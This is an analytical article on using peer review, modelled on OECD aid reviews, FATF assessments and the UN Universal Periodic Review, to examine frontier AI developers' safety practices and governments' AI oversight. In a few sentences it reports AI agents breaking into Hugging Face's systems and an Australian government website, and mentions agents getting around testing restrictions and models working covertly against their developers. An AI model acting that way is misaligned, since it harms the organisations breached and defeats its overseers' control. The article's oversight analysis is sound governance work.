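# Peer review of frontier AI safety practices and the role of civil society

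## What peer review is and what it could examine in AI

Peer review, as governments use the term, is the assessment of one state or organisation by others of the same kind against a shared standard. It produces findings and recommendations, which the reviewed party is free to ignore. Governments have reviewed one another in this way since the early 1960s, on subjects including economic management, foreign aid and corruption. In artificial intelligence (AI), peer review could examine the governments that oversee the most capable systems and the companies that train those systems, known as frontier developers. Civil society organisations, such as rights groups, trade unions and safety campaigns, already contribute to many reviews between states and have an obvious interest in reviews of AI.

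The usual definition of peer review comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies. *Peer Review*, a study Fabrizio Pagani prepared in the OECD's legal directorate, defines the practice as the "systematic examination and assessment of the performance of a State by other States". Under this definition, the aim is to help the reviewed state make better policy, adopt best practices and comply with established standards. *L'examen par les pairs* (2003), an OECD chapter that draws on Pagani's study, describes the exercise as friendly and based on mutual trust. It is also reciprocal. The OECD wrote on an archived page about the method that today's reviewers "will be in the hot seat themselves tomorrow".

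Pagani wrote about states, but the wording does not limit the method to them. The United Nations' network of evaluation offices (UNEG, 2023) uses nearly the same terms to describe its reviews of how UN organisations evaluate their own work. Such reviews depend on trust, which may not exist between rival companies.

### Neighbouring practices

A peer review differs from a trial in that examiners cannot issue binding judgments or impose sanctions. The OECD chapter also distinguishes it from a fact-finding mission, in which an independent team investigates what happened in a particular case, and from routine reporting, in which a state sends data to an outside body that analyses it without the dialogue of a review.

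In AI the likelier confusions are with five other practices:

- In an audit, a paid professional checks records against fixed criteria and signs an opinion, as an accounting firm does with a company's annual accounts.
- A model evaluation tests the AI system and not the organisation behind it: the evaluation group Apollo Research, for instance, will examine whether OpenAI's models could work covertly against their developers' intentions, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.
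- A regulator's inspection rests on a legal power to enter and to punish, such as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission holds over power reactors.
- A self-report is the party's own account of its practices; one example is the HAIP reporting framework, a voluntary OECD-run questionnaire on how organisations apply the G7's code of conduct for advanced AI.
- An outside ranking needs no consent from the organisations it grades, and the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, publishes one of AI developers under the name AI Safety Index.

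A peer review can include several of these. It nearly always contains a self-report, and examiners of an AI developer would surely want to read its model evaluations. Any weakness in those evaluations would also weaken the review. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports open questions about the science of such tests and the independence of the people who run them.

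### The stages of a review

The OECD's Development Assistance Committee (DAC), in which donor governments compare their foreign aid programmes, is a good example of peer review. Member governments must undergo reviews and also review other members, and the committee usually completes five reviews a year. The details below come from the OECD's *DAC Peer Review Methodology, Updated 2023* (2023) unless another source is cited.

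A peer review starts from a standard, which may be a treaty, a set of guidelines or a list of numerical targets. Reviews against guidelines are the most common, according to the OECD chapter. Examiners may also hold a country to its own stated objectives and to the recommendations of its last review, as Universitat Pompeu Fabra's *OECD and harder governance* explains. DAC members have approved a single analytical framework so that readers can compare reviews of different donors.

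The reviewed party then writes its self-report. A DAC member's report covers its strengths, difficulties and progress since the last review. The member sends it to the secretariat, the permanent staff who run the process, at least eight weeks before the examiners arrive. Meanwhile, the review team asks the member's partners for their view of it as a donor, and the team and the member agree on three to five areas for the review to focus on.

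The secretariat chooses two member governments as examiners, in practice before the self-report comes in. Where possible, they are similar in size and complexity to the donor under review. Each government sends two senior officials with at least ten years' experience and pays their costs. The four officials represent the whole committee rather than their own governments.

Next, the team normally spends four to five days at the donor's headquarters, where it meets the head of the aid agency, other departments, national auditors, members of parliament, civil society groups, businesses and researchers. It then spends three to five days in a country that receives the donor's aid, to see how policy works in practice. Under the procedure the OECD described in 2003, the donor chose that country in consultation with the secretariat. Under the 2023 rules, the donor proposes at least three countries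 and the team picks one. The change is small but sensible, since a host who decides what visitors see can influence what they conclude. An AI developer could likewise influence its examiners by choosing which teams, logs or unreleased models they see.

After the visit, the secretariat's lead analyst drafts the report. The donor checks the facts and discusses the findings before the team writes its recommendations. The draft then goes to a plenary meeting of all members, where the committee questions the donor. The team and the donor agree on any changes to the recommendations in an editing session straight afterwards, and the committee then approves the text in writing.

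Most OECD bodies adopt reports by consensus, which ordinarily gives every member a veto, including the country under review. Yet the same OECD chapter that describes this rule also warns that the reviewed country must not be able to block all or part of the final report, and calls undue influence by that country the greatest threat to the credibility of the process. The two statements are compatible only if members refrain from using the veto that the rule gives them.

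The review is then published, with a launch event if the donor agrees. For follow-up, the methodology "highly" recommends, but does not require, a written response from the donor within six months and a mid-term review by the secretariat within three years.

The OECD chapter acknowledges that the secretariat usually does much of the work in a peer review. Comley (2007), a former vice-chair of the OECD's economic review committee, wrote in *Peer review in the context of regional integration* that the role of the committee's examiners had shrunk over time to that of lead discussants. Peer review for AI would therefore need, in addition to willing peers, a permanent staff able to read a developer's technical records and write a fair report on them.

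### Transparency, pressure and learning

No one can compel the reviewed party to act, so a review has to influence it in some other way. In *Peer review and compliance with international anti-corruption norms*, Jongen (2021) sorts the possibilities into three processes. She studies the OECD's Working Group on Bribery, whose members review one another's enforcement of laws against bribing foreign officials.

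Transparency comes first because the other two depend on it. A government that prosecutes its exporters for bribery puts them at a disadvantage against firms from countries that don't, so each government has reason to hold back until it knows that the others are enforcing too. Regular reviews provide that knowledge. An AI developer that delays a release to finish its safety tests is in much the same position and would like to know that its competitors do the same.

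Peer review can put pressure on countries in two ways. Officials feel pressure in the meeting room when they must explain a poor record to their counterparts, with their country's standing at stake. Public pressure comes from outside, when journalists and campaigners take up the published findings. Jongen notes that a review can mobilise this public pressure but cannot itself exert it. League tables increase both kinds of pressure, but according to the OECD chapter, they can also turn the review into a diplomatic quarrel over rankings unless the countries have accepted clear rules beforehand.

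Peer review also helps participants learn, and the examiners may learn as much as those they examine. Participants find out what an ambiguous obligation means in practice, copy methods that work elsewhere and get to know people who do the same job in other countries.

These processes draw on three theories of why states break agreements they have signed. Enforcement theorists think states comply when they expect to gain more than they lose, so the remedy is to monitor them and penalize violations. Management theorists think most failures are inadvertent, because the rules are unclear or the state lacks money and skilled people, so states need help, and punishing them is useless or harmful. Constructivists think states comply with norms they regard as legitimate, and that repeated dealings with colleagues abroad can change what officials believe is right. Jongen notes that many scholars treat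 the three theories as complementary.

The cause of a failing still matters, because different causes need different remedies. Suppose a developer releases a model without running a test it had promised. Its managers may have feared losing a month to a competitor, nobody in the company may have known how to build a reliable test, or the engineers may have thought the test pointless. Exposing the failing might correct the first problem. It would do little for the second, where the company needs a method, and in the third it could entrench the engineers' view.

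Experts disagree about how much peer pressure can achieve. Comley, an Australian Treasury official, argued that it rarely if ever works unless the policy is already in the reviewed country's interest, and that pushing harder would almost certainly undermine the process. The reviewed country nearly always knows more about its own affairs than its examiners do, so the review depends on what it chooses to disclose, and a country that expects punishment discloses less. In his view, a process with sanctions is no longer pure peer review. He treated learning as central and added a use that Jongen's three headings do not quite capture, which is that a review can strengthen officials who already want a reform but face powerful interests at home. A safety team inside an AI company might welcome similar support.

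Comley's argument depends on his stated premise that each country gains when the others succeed. That assumption is fair for trading partners but looks much weaker for companies competing for the same customers. Safety may be an exception, since a serious accident at one developer would probably bring distrust and regulation on all of them.

### Governments and developers as subjects

A review of governments would examine what each state does to oversee frontier AI. One natural subject is the state's AI safety institute, a government-backed technical body that tests advanced AI models. Britain set up the first in 2023, and the United States soon followed. These are now called the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, respectively. Examiners could ask whether such a body has enough skilled staff, whether it sees models before their release, and who in government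 must act when it finds a danger. They could also ask whether the law obliges developers to report serious incidents, and what officials have done with the reports.

A review of a developer would naturally start with its safety framework, the published policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework are two examples. Each company sets the terms of its own commitments and can change them.

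The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for independent assessment of companies' training, deployment, oversight, operational and safeguard practices, as well as of significant incidents. The letter is about outside evaluators, but competitors reviewing each other could examine the same practices and incidents.

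Jongen distinguishes between implementation (adopting the rules an agreement calls for), compliance (behaving as the agreement requires) and effectiveness (reducing the underlying problem). For an AI developer, publishing a framework and appointing people to run it counts as implementation. To judge compliance, examiners would need to see whether the company ran the tests it promised and held a model back when the results called for it. A model evaluation can reveal a dangerous capability, but finding out who learned of the result and what they did next requires an inquiry into the organisation. Most reviews cannot judge effectiveness. Jongen points out that there are no reliable figures on the scale of the problem even for foreign bribery. The worst harms that people fear from AI have no track record to measure.

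### Why the question became pressing in 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. ITPro reported that further admissions followed, including one about the hacking of an Australian government website. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has since sued OpenAI and alleged that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". No court has yet tested that allegation. The incidents turned attention from what the models could do to how the companies supervised them, which a review of safety practices is meant to examine.

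In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly endorsed the idea, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. At the end of the month, President Trump presented a voluntary accord that encouraged AI companies to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator.

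None of this is peer review, because the evaluators do not train frontier models and the companies they assess will not assess them in turn. A joint standards body planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic comes closer, because the developers would run it themselves. They hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. But *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes the purpose under discussion as testing advanced models before deployment. That would be model evaluation run by the industry, and it would become peer review only if the companies also agreed to open their practices to one another.

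## The standard and the evidence

If the standard in a peer review is vague, examiners can offer advice but can't show that anyone has fallen short. A useful test is whether two examiners from rival companies, reading the same documents, would agree that a developer had broken a given commitment. Five texts could plausibly serve as the standard for frontier developers, and their results on this test vary widely.

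### Five candidate standards

The Hiroshima code of conduct, which G7 ministers adopted in December 2023, encourages developers of advanced AI to take 11 actions. These include identifying and reducing risks, reporting publicly and helping users recognise AI-generated content. The code is voluntary, and its actions are so broad that almost any company can claim to have taken them. For example, a developer could claim to have worked on identifying risks after running one weak test before a release.

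Some of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments are easier to check than others. Sixteen organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, accepted them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in France. That promise has a deadline and a visible result, so anyone can check it. The signatories also promised to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below them. According to the copy in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024), it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but each company sets its own thresholds and does its own assessment. Under an even weaker paragraph, signatories agree to explain how, "if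 at all", outsiders help to assess whether they keep to their frameworks, so a company that involves no outsiders can comply by saying so.

A company's own safety framework can be the most precise standard, because it can name the test, the score that triggers action and the manager who must approve a release. It can also be worded so loosely that it is very hard to break. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) quotes Google's framework on models that reach a critical level of capability and pose a serious, unmitigated risk to public safety. For such models, Google writes, "we aim to share relevant information with appropriate government authorities" where doing so will help to make frontier AI safe. Google decides whether a model poses such a risk and whether sharing would help, and even then promises only to aim to share, so an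 examiner who found that Google had told no authority would struggle to show a breach.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more demanding. Signing it is voluntary and is one way for companies to meet duties under the EU's AI Act. Commitment 8 covers who in a company is responsible for managing the most serious risks. One of its measures requires the company to define and allocate four responsibilities (risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance) and to describe the allocation in its safety framework. A company that leaves any of the four unassigned fails this measure. The wording still leaves room for argument. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published by DG CNECT, the European Commission's digital department, is devoted to interpreting this one commitment. It gives a detailed checklist for the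 four responsibilities but only a list of priorities for another measure, on promoting a healthy risk culture. Examiners could use the checklist almost as it stands, but they would find it much harder to fail a company on its culture.

California's SB 53 gives legal force to companies' own frameworks by requiring large developers to publish and follow them. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), describes the thinking behind the law. The state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while public bodies gain the power to verify the companies' claims. The report lists how detailed frameworks must be among the choices California faces in implementing the law. If the state accepts frameworks with little detail, a developer can reduce its legal exposure by promising less.

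Of the five, only the EU code contains many requirements precise enough that a developer could fail them as written. The Seoul commitments contain a few. Under SB 53 and the companies' frameworks, whether a developer can fail depends on what it has written. This gives companies a reason to be vague, because examiners can catch a developer breaking an exact promise but not a vague one. A peer review could reduce the problem by using the more precise parts of the EU code as a minimum for everyone and then holding each developer to whatever it has promised beyond that. Reviews of foreign aid already combine a common framework with the donor's own stated objectives.

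### What developers already report

For evidence, examiners could start with the HAIP reporting framework, which the OECD built at the G7's request and launched in February 2025. Organisations answer questions under seven themes, which together cover the 11 actions of the Hiroshima code:

1. how the organisation finds and assesses risks
2. how it controls those risks and keeps its systems secure
3. what it publishes about its systems' abilities and limits
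4. who is in charge internally, and how staff handle incidents
5. how it helps people recognise AI-generated text and images
6. what research it does or pays for on safety and harm to society
7. how it tries to spread the benefits of AI

The OECD published 25 reports in 2025. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon filed reports, as did Japanese electronics and telecoms companies, several very small consultancies and a preparatory school in South Korea. The original questionnaire had 39 open questions and no page limit. Anthropic's report was 10 pages long, Google's 28, OpenAI's 30 and Microsoft's 60.

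*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough independent study of these reports. The researchers read the first 24, interviewed people who had designed or used the framework, and collected 110 survey responses. They found that most answers were general and difficult to verify. Companies described their red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, but rarely gave figures that would show how well it worked. Some of the developers under the heaviest public scrutiny gave less detail than they could have and referred readers to documents they had already published. Answers lacked detail partly because many questions took the form "Does your organization do X?" without asking how.

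Most organisations did not clearly separate what they were doing from what they planned or were still piloting. This is the most damaging finding for a peer review, because an examiner needs to know which is which before testing any claim.

The OECD launched the revised *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* on 28 May 2026. Several questions now combine tick-boxes with written answers. One offers a list of ways to find risks, including red teaming by the company's own staff and by independent outsiders. It also covers whether a national AI safety institute took part. Elsewhere, companies must explain in their own words how they define thresholds for severe risks and how they decide to deploy a model, including who has the authority, what evidence that person needs and who must sign off. Examiners could use the answers about deployment decisions to work out whose files to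 request.

Organisations submitted 31 reports between June and September 2026, and the new format makes them easier to count and compare. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* finds that 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy AI agents. Of these, 20 report specific practices for identifying the risks of agents, but only eight describe assessing the whole system, including the tools an agent can use and the data it can reach.

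These figures count developers' claims. For example, a developer can tick a box to say that it restricts internet access while testing its systems. After the Hugging Face breach, examiners would want to know whether any agent had got around that restriction, which they can't learn from a ticked box.

The rise from 25 reports to 31 is also weak evidence about frontier AI. France, which held the G7 presidency in 2026, went from no reports to nine, including one from RATP, the Paris transport operator. Among the companies that train large models, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft filed again and Cohere filed for the first time. Meta, xAI and Mistral are not on the OECD's public list for either year, and Amazon had not filed under the new version by late November 2026. All four signed the Seoul commitments, which include a promise of public transparency. Mistral and Amazon were also among the more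 than 50 organisations that had pledged to use version 2.0 when the OECD (2026) launched it. Fewer than half of them had filed by late November, although they can still do so. No Chinese developer is on the list. The framework is open only to organisations in certain jurisdictions, such as OECD members and countries that adhere to the OECD's recommendation on AI.

According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, the secretariat checks that an organisation is eligible, has answered every question and has provided working links. It does not check whether the answers are true. Instead, the organisation attests that they are accurate to the best of its knowledge. The OECD may remove an organisation from its list for giving false information or acting inconsistently with its report, but someone other than the secretariat would have to discover the problem.

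A HAIP report therefore resembles the document a donor government submits before its peer review, but no examiners question it afterwards. Bogen and colleagues propose a modest improvement, in which companies would state which parts of a report an independent auditor had checked, who the auditor was, when they checked and what they found. Stronger measures may meet resistance. University of Tokyo researchers interviewed 11 of the organisations that had filed reports and met objections when they suggested scoring or ranking the reports.

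A review could at least reuse material that companies prepare for other purposes. In June 2026 CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, compared the new HAIP questionnaire with the EU's AI Act and code of practice. According to the OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, 80% of the questions concern matters that the EU rules also cover, and 58% of those, or a little under half of the whole questionnaire, align strongly or partially. Companies that have gathered evidence for European regulators could show much of it to examiners as well, if they were willing.

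### Rules on paper and results in practice

A company can have an excellent safety framework and ignore it. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering and terrorist financing, has long dealt with the same problem in governments. It rates each country both on whether it has the required laws and institutions and on how well they work in practice.

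The first rating, for technical compliance, covers whether the country has the laws, regulations and powers that the FATF's 40 Recommendations require. The second, for effectiveness, covers whether those laws produce results. According to FATF's *The 2022 and 2013 Methodologies for Assessing Technical Compliance*, assessors look at 11 "immediate outcomes", one of which is that the authorities investigate money laundering and prosecute offenders. They rate the country on each outcome, from low to high.

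The two ratings can differ widely. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that Pakistan had made major progress on the technical recommendations while assessors still rated it low on most of the outcomes. Pakistan was not unusual. AML Intelligence (2022), a trade publication, reported that 43% of FATF countries had reached a high or substantial level of effectiveness in the previous round of evaluations. Among members of the FATF's regional counterparts, many of them countries with fewer resources, the share was 14%. A review that looked only at countries' laws would have missed most of these shortcomings.

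Two of the FATF's working rules would suit AI well. FATF's *Handout 5th Round Methodology* puts the burden of proof on the country, which must demonstrate that it is taking effective action. FATF (2022) instructs assessors to begin with the country's own analysis of its risks but not to accept it uncritically. If they disagree with it and cannot settle the matter with the authorities, they explain the disagreement in the report and use their own view for the rest of the assessment. Examiners of an AI developer would often have to begin with the developer's own analysis too, because it will usually be the only detailed account of what the model can do.

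In a review of a government's AI oversight, the technical rating would cover whether there is a legal duty to report incidents and whether the AI safety institute has a right to see unreleased models. The effectiveness rating would depend on how many major models the institute had tested in time and whether any official had acted on the results. In a review of a developer, the technical rating would cover whether the safety framework contains usable thresholds and names the person who decides. The effectiveness rating would depend on whether the safeguards held up against skilled attackers, how quickly staff noticed incidents, and whether a bad test result had ever delayed a release.

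Effectiveness would be harder to rate in AI than in finance. Money laundering happens constantly, so assessors can ask for evidence of investigations and convictions. With the gravest AI risks, an absence of incidents could mean that a developer is careful, that it has been lucky or that its monitoring is too poor to detect problems. Examiners would have to rely on intermediate results, such as how safeguards perform under attack, and acknowledge that these are only partial evidence of safety. Reviews would also need to be more frequent. The FATF has shortened its cycle from an average of ten years to six, but a developer may replace its leading model several times in six months.

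### Testing a developer against its own promises

Third-party compliance reviews can provide some of this evidence even if companies have not agreed on a common standard. In such a review, an independent outsider checks whether a developer is keeping to its own safety framework. Homewood and colleagues, in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), expect these reviews to improve compliance and reassure people inside and outside the company, but also see risks to information security, extra costs and possible damage to the company's reputation. They set out options, from minimal to comprehensive, for what information the reviewer sees, how the reviewer judges compliance and how much to publish.

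Competitors could use the same method, although a rival's staff would make the security problem worse. A more basic limitation is that a company with a weak framework can pass easily.

The Seoul commitments provide a convenient example of how it might work. In the fourth paragraph, signatories agree to set out processes under which they continue to develop and deploy a model "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds". Residual risks are those that remain once safeguards are in place. Suppose that a developer has released a new model during the period under review. Examiners could divide the promise into four questions:

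| Review question | Documents needed | The developer fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Did it set its thresholds before testing the model? | Every dated version of the safety framework, with the reasons for each change | It had no threshold that examiners can apply, or it relaxed one after seeing the results and published no explanation |
| Did it test the model it released? | The test plan, the full results, and records that link the tested version to the released one | A test that its framework requires is missing, came after the release, or covered a version that later received more training |
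| Did the responsible person conclude that the remaining risks were below the thresholds? | The signed decision, the papers that person received, and any written objections from staff | No written conclusion predates the release |
| Were the safeguards behind that conclusion working on the day of release? | Deployment settings, results of attacks on the safeguards, and monitoring logs | The conclusion relied on a safeguard that was missing or switched off |

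The developer passes only if it passes all four questions for every model the examiners select. The examiners should choose the models, since a developer could otherwise offer its best-documented release. A missing record counts as a failure, following the FATF's rule on the burden of proof. If a document is too sensitive to leave the building, examiners can read it there. The promise also covers further development, so examiners should apply the same questions to at least one model that the developer is still training or uses only internally. For that model, the relevant date is when the developer decided to continue development.

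Some of these rules are strict. A small amount of extra training after the final test may not change a model much, so a developer could reasonably ask for an exception. But the examiners and the developer should agree on any exception before the review begins, because once it is under way, each side will know which answer it prefers.

A developer could pass and still have made a dangerous mistake, such as setting its thresholds too high or reading its test results too optimistically. Under the Seoul wording, whether a company can go ahead depends on its own assessment, so a company that honestly misjudges the risk has still kept its promise. Examiners who disagree with the assessment should record this separately from the pass or fail result, as FATF assessors do when they reject a country's account of its risks.

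### What indices can show about governments

Reviewing a government in this way takes months of work by people with access to its officials. Indices take less work and cover far more countries. The OECD.AI Index assesses countries' progress in implementing the OECD's recommendation on AI. The Global Index on Responsible AI, from the Global Center on AI Governance, a South African think tank, compares 135 countries with the help of 135 regional experts. The figures below come from the think tank's announcement of the index's second edition, carried by the business news site Zawya.

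The index is good at establishing what exists on paper. It finds that 73 of the 135 countries have adopted a national AI policy or equivalent, and that 36 have working arrangements for civil society organisations to take part in AI governance. It can also show whether rules are binding. In the Global South, 78% of the frameworks it identified are non-binding, compared with 42% in the Global North. Readers can check such findings against published laws and policies, and examiners could use them to prepare the technical half of a two-part review.

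The index is less reliable on practice. Its researchers found evidence of implementation in 55% of the cases where a framework was active, and in 45% of such cases in the Global South. In the remaining cases, a government may have done the work and published nothing about it, and those with the least money for reporting will look worst. Only 18% of the countries require public disclosure of the algorithmic systems that government uses, so in most places researchers depend on whatever officials choose to release. Even where researchers find evidence of implementation, it does not establish that a rule worked. Countries can also act without a framework. On AI literacy, 71 countries have one, but 106 show some activity.

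The index covers five areas linked to human rights, such as labour and the use of AI in public services, and its data end in September 2025. A country could score well even if its AI safety institute had no access to unreleased models. Much of such an institute's work is also confidential, because its reports may describe weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. To learn whether it tested a model in time, and whether a minister read the result, examiners would have to question the people involved and see the unpublished files.

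## Governments reviewing governments

Governments have questioned one another's officials for decades, but their procedures differ widely. In the OECD's aid committee, two governments spend days examining a third. In the Universal Periodic Review, the United Nations (UN) review of every member state's human rights record, any government can comment on any other in a session of a few hours. Researchers have looked for political favouritism in both systems, and their results are a useful guide for governments that might one day review one another's oversight of AI.

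### Two examiners or the whole membership

In Australia's latest aid review, for example, Finland and Ireland were the examiners, and Thailand, which does not belong to the committee, sent an observer. The team met foreign ministry officials in Timor-Leste in June 2025, and the OECD had published the report by January 2026. Hill (2026) points out in *Friendly pressure*, a Devpolicy Blog article, that no Australian government has commissioned an independent aid review since 2011. The committee's reviews are therefore the only regular outside assessment of the country's aid programme as a whole. Peer review could easily become the only regular outside assessment of a government's AI oversight too, because its parliament and national auditors may have nobody who can judge how well an AI safety institute tests models.

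The Universal Periodic Review, which began in 2008, has no examiners in this sense. Before a session, governments can read the reviewed state's self-report, a compilation of UN findings, and a summary of submissions from civil society organisations and others. The session usually lasts three and a half hours, with 70 minutes for the reviewed state and 140 for all the others. If 100 of them ask to speak, each gets 84 seconds, enough to do little more than praise a reform and read out a few recommendations.

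Three states, known as the troika, prepare the report afterwards. They have no special role in the questioning, and their report records the proceedings rather than giving a joint judgment. No team visits the country, and nobody has to reconcile contradictory recommendations. The reviewed state then says publicly whether it accepts each recommendation or "notes" it, which amounts to declining it.

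That public answer is the best feature of the UN procedure. The aid committee only encourages its members to respond in writing. The UN review also covers every country, including those that would never qualify for a group of like-minded states. North Korea undergoes it and comments on other countries' records on the same terms as any other government. But universal membership makes the review shallower. A government can get through a UN session without showing anyone a file, so the format would be nearly useless for finding out whether an institute tested a model in time.

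### How politics gets in

Terman and Voeten (2018) analysed more than 40,000 recommendations from the first two rounds of the UN's Universal Periodic Review. They tested four kinds of tie between states: similar positions in world politics, military alliances, arms sales and humanitarian aid. On average, states criticised their strategic partners less severely. But when partners did criticise, the reviewed government was more likely to accept their recommendations than substantively identical ones from other states. Terman and Voeten could not determine whether the reviews changed how governments treat people.

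The finding about acceptance is a reason to hesitate before excluding allies to avoid soft reviews. A panel of rivals would probably write a tougher report, but the reviewed government would find it easier to dismiss.

In the aid committee, politics could influence reviews earlier, when members decide who examines whom. The secretariat proposes the examiners, but the committee works by consensus, so a government can object and press for friendlier ones. Iannantuoni, Dietrich and Reinsberg (2024), in *Who Reviews Whom, Where, and Why?*, looked for signs of this in reviews from 1962 to 2020. They concluded that the secretariat's rules drove the choice of examiners, while reviewed governments had some influence over which countries the examiners visited. The details below come from the study's 2022 draft, so some figures may differ from the published version.

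For each of 516 reviews, the researchers listed every pair of members that could have served as examiners and compared the pair that did serve with the rest. They estimated that a pair was over 55% more likely to serve if at least one examiner was in the same size category as the reviewed donor. A shared language also seemed to make selection more likely. Political closeness made no consistent difference, whether measured by votes in the UN General Assembly, the ideology of governing parties or the way each country runs its economy. There was a weak tendency to match donors with governments that voted similarly, but it disappeared once the researchers accounted for the secretariat's own criteria. The secretariat also avoided an obvious conflict of interest by almost never having EU countries examine the aid given by the EU's own institutions, with only two exceptions in nearly 60 years.

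This is stronger evidence against systematic favouritism than for any full account of how the secretariat chooses examiners. Since 2016 there have been 28 potential examiners, which makes 378 possible pairs, and the criteria the researchers measured explain very little about which pair the secretariat picks. Favouritism is also easier to avoid in this committee because its members are mostly wealthy democracies. Frontier AI involves a more varied group of governments and more contested standards, and Iannantuoni and colleagues acknowledge that governments may push harder for friendly examiners under either condition.

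Reviewed governments influenced which countries examiners visited. The donor draws up the shortlist, and the committee's guidance asks it to pick countries that are important to its programme and representative of it. In 116 reviews from 1996 to 2020, examiners were about four percentage points more likely to assess a donor's work in one of its former colonies than in another country, even after the researchers allowed for how much aid each country received. That difference is large because a recipient's average chance of selection was little more than 1%.

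The researchers suspect that donors wanted to show off their closest relationships. Former colonies may also just be convenient, since their officials often speak the donor's language. Convenience also seems to be part of why teams tended to go to countries that keep good statistics and rarely or never went to Afghanistan, India or Iraq, although these were among the largest recipients of aid. Iannantuoni and colleagues did not test whether visits to former colonies produced more favorable reports.

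They did not measure how severe the reports were, so a properly chosen pair of examiners may still be too lenient. Bond (2024), a British network of aid and development charities, complained that the committee had given the UK an "easy ride" in its latest review and that donors were in effect marking their own homework. Impartial selection removes one source of leniency, but officials are still reluctant to embarrass a colleague who will be examining their own government in a few years.

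The main lesson for AI is to keep the reviewed government from choosing its examiners or the cases they study. A secretariat should select the examiners under published rules, and the government should be able to object only on the grounds of a conflict of interest. The examiners should then choose the cases, as they would in a review of a developer. The closest equivalent to a field visit would be a detailed review of how officials had handled particular AI models, so officials should have to give the examiners a complete list of the models they have handled.

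The UN evidence also suggests pairing an examiner that is politically close to the reviewed government with one that isn't. The more distant examiner has less reason to hold back, and the closer one is more likely to persuade the people it criticises.

### What people have proposed for AI

The UN AI Advisory Body, which the Secretary-General set up in October 2023, came close to proposing reviews of this kind. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), ranks seven possible tasks for international institutions by "hardness", or roughly how much each would demand of states. "Reporting and peer review" is the second hardest, just below a category that covers compliance with norms.

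*Governing AI for Humanity* (2023), the interim report of the UN AI Advisory Body, gives little detail on peer review. The sixth task it lists is to monitor risks, report incidents and coordinate emergency responses, and the description does not mention peers. The closest it comes is a suggestion, under the seventh task, that the UN could encourage states to report on AI as they do for the Universal Periodic Review. The body's members also estimated that monitoring and verification might take 36 months to establish, a period that ends in December 2026 if counted from the report's publication in December 2023.

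The UN AI Advisory Body took a more cautious position in its final report. After consulting governments and others, it reported that harder functions such as monitoring, reporting and enforcement would need treaty obligations first and that the case for them "was not yet made". It also found little support among states for an expensive new organisation. None of its seven recommendations would have governments review one another's oversight, though they include a scientific panel and a twice-yearly policy dialogue where governments could volunteer information about serious AI incidents.

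These arguments are reasonable against an enforcement agency but weak against peer review. The aid committee examines its members without any treaty on how to give aid. The advisory body itself praised the FATF for damaging the reputations of countries that don't comply, even though it has no treaty behind it. Peer review would also need far fewer staff than an agency with powers of inspection, because the members supply the examiners.

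The advisory body did not rule out something stronger if the risks grew. One trigger it mentioned was the prospect of AI systems that people cannot control or contain, which looks less remote since the Hugging Face breach of 2026.

Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, had already sketched an organisation that would set safety standards for advanced AI, help countries to apply them and possibly monitor compliance. The group included researchers at Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as academics. They compared their proposed body to three existing ones, which check on states in quite different ways:

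- The International Atomic Energy Agency employs its own inspectors, who verify that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons.
- The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits how countries oversee aviation safety, and a country that falls short can lose access to other countries' markets.
- The FATF relies on peer review, and on the damage that a bad result does to a country's reputation.

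Ho and colleagues doubted whether any organisation could set standards fast enough to keep up with AI, or persuade the countries that matter to join. They also thought adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides would be very hard, although rival powers might share an interest in safety.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a more detailed plan, in which states would create an International AI Organization to certify jurisdictions rather than companies or individual models. Each government would regulate the developers on its own territory, and the organisation would check whether that regulation met a minimum international standard. The plan borrows from the FATF, ICAO and the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping regulator.

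Trade restrictions would give states a reason to seek certification. Participating states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could also stop exporting specialised chips to them. To keep their own certificates, members might have to write these bans into domestic law. Trager and colleagues argue that this would reverse the usual problem with international sanctions, because states would have to act together to avoid punishing a violator rather than to punish one.

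Somebody would still have to decide whether a jurisdiction deserved its certificate, and peer review is one way to do that. But a review that could close off export markets would feel very different from the one Australia went through, and Comley warned that countries disclose less when they expect punishment. It would make sense for governments to run reviews without trade penalties for a few years, until they know which questions they can answer from the evidence, and then decide whether to attach consequences. Trager and colleagues suggest that a small group of states could start and let others join later.

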